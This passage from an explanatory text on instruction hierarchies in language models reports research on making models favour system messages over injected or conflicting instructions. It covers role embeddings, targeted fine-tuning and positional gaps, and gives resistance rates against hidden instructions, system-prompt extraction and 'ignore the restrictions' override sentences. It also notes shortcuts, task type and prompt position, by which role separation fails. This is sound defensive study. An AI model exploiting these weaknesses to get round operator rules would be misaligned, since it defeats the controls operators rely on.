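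Training can also target a small part of the network. *Don't Forget the Enjoin*, by Shi, Wan and colleagues, presents FocalLoRA, a method that finds the attention heads whose behaviour changes most when instructions conflict and trains only those. In an 8B Llama model, it adjusted about 1.5 million parameters (0.0188% of the total) and raised compliance with the system message by 35.52%.

### Marking every token with its role

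A word normally starts out as the same vector whoever wrote it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second learned vector to every token:

$$\text{input vector} = e_{\text{token}} + e_{\text{role}}$$

Four role vectors mark system text, user text, outside data and the model's own output. The word "recommend" therefore starts with a different representation in a web page than in the system message, and this difference doesn't fade over a long document, as the effect of a single marker at the top might.

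The researchers trained Llama-2-13B with and without role vectors, then hid instructions in the data it had to process. When the training examples contained no attacks, the model resisted 66.4% of the hidden instructions with role vectors and 50.6% with special marker tokens alone. When the examples did contain attacks, both versions resisted more than 99% of similar attacks. On less familiar attacks, the model resisted 90.3% with role vectors and 82.9% without them.

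Like a role marker, a role vector is only a hint and can't block a word's influence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives limited protection against attackers who adapt to it. They tested only models with 8B and 13B parameters.

### Learning the role or learning a shortcut

After hierarchy training, a model could score well by recognising suspicious wording anywhere in the prompt, without having learned to tell roles apart, because most tests put the suspicious instruction only in the user message or tool output.

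Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained GPT-3.5 on hierarchy examples and gave it a system message that restricted what it could answer. They then added a sentence telling it to ignore the restrictions, either in the user message or in the system message, where the operator has every right to lift them. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. The model without this training refused 100% and 74% of the time, respectively, so it was more sensitive to the role.

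To find out what models use in place of roles, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples without attacks and found two shortcuts. The first was the type of task. The model treated familiar tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Its replies hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance from 33% to 96% on one set of attacks that try to extract the system message.

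The second shortcut was closeness to the start of the prompt. In one test, the system message told the model to check for a password and answer yes or no, while the user tried to make it say another word. The model resisted every time when the password rule came first, but less than half the time when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the rule. Shifting the rule's position numbers without adding text also weakened the rule, so position was at least part of the cause.

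If a product puts several pages of tool definitions before the operator's rules, a model with this shortcut might treat the definitions as authoritative and the rules as ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to change the position numbers during training and use, leaving a gap between the system message and the user message. If the system message ends at position 8, the user message might begin at 521 instead of 9. The order within each message stays the same. The gap is still a positional signal, but it always falls where the role changes, however long the system message is.

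With the original training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance to the extraction attacks from 33% to 62%, but it lowered resistance on another test from 90% to 85%. Gemma-2-9B improved or stayed the same on all four tests. On ordinary password checks, Llama's accuracy was 96% to 97%, compared with 98% without the gap.

Chen and colleagues' examples avoid the first shortcut, because each instruction appears in both roles, but they don't rule out the second, because the system message still comes first. A convincing test of any hierarchy training would move the same instruction between roles, as in the system authority delta, and also put filler before the operator's rules.

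### What one source gains, another loses

Jiang and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying $\tau$. When Llama3-8B answered from memory alone, it was right on 2% of the questions where only the document was right, and on 92% of those where only its memory was right. At $\tau = 0.75$, those figures were 71% and 18%. We can use these figures to work out how often each setting would be right in a product where both kinds of conflict occur.

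| Share of conflicts in which the document is right | Memory only | $\tau = 0.75$ | Adaptive regime routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 34% | 46% |
| 50% | 47% | 45% | 54% |
| 90% | 11% | 66% | 71% |

The adaptive method beats the fixed weight in every row, so a better design can reduce the trade-off. Some trade-off remains, because memory alone is still best when most of the conflicting documents are wrong. As with source-priority instructions, a designer has to measure how often the product's own documents are right before choosing a setting.

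Conflicts between instructions have no such measure, because neither instruction is true or false. The designer has to decide whose instructions should take priority, and a general method applies that decision to everything in the favoured message. If Harbour Travel trained its assistant to obey the system message so that customers couldn't persuade it to ignore the booking rules, the same training would probably make it harder for a customer who asks for the cheapest flight to override "Recommend Corvane Air".
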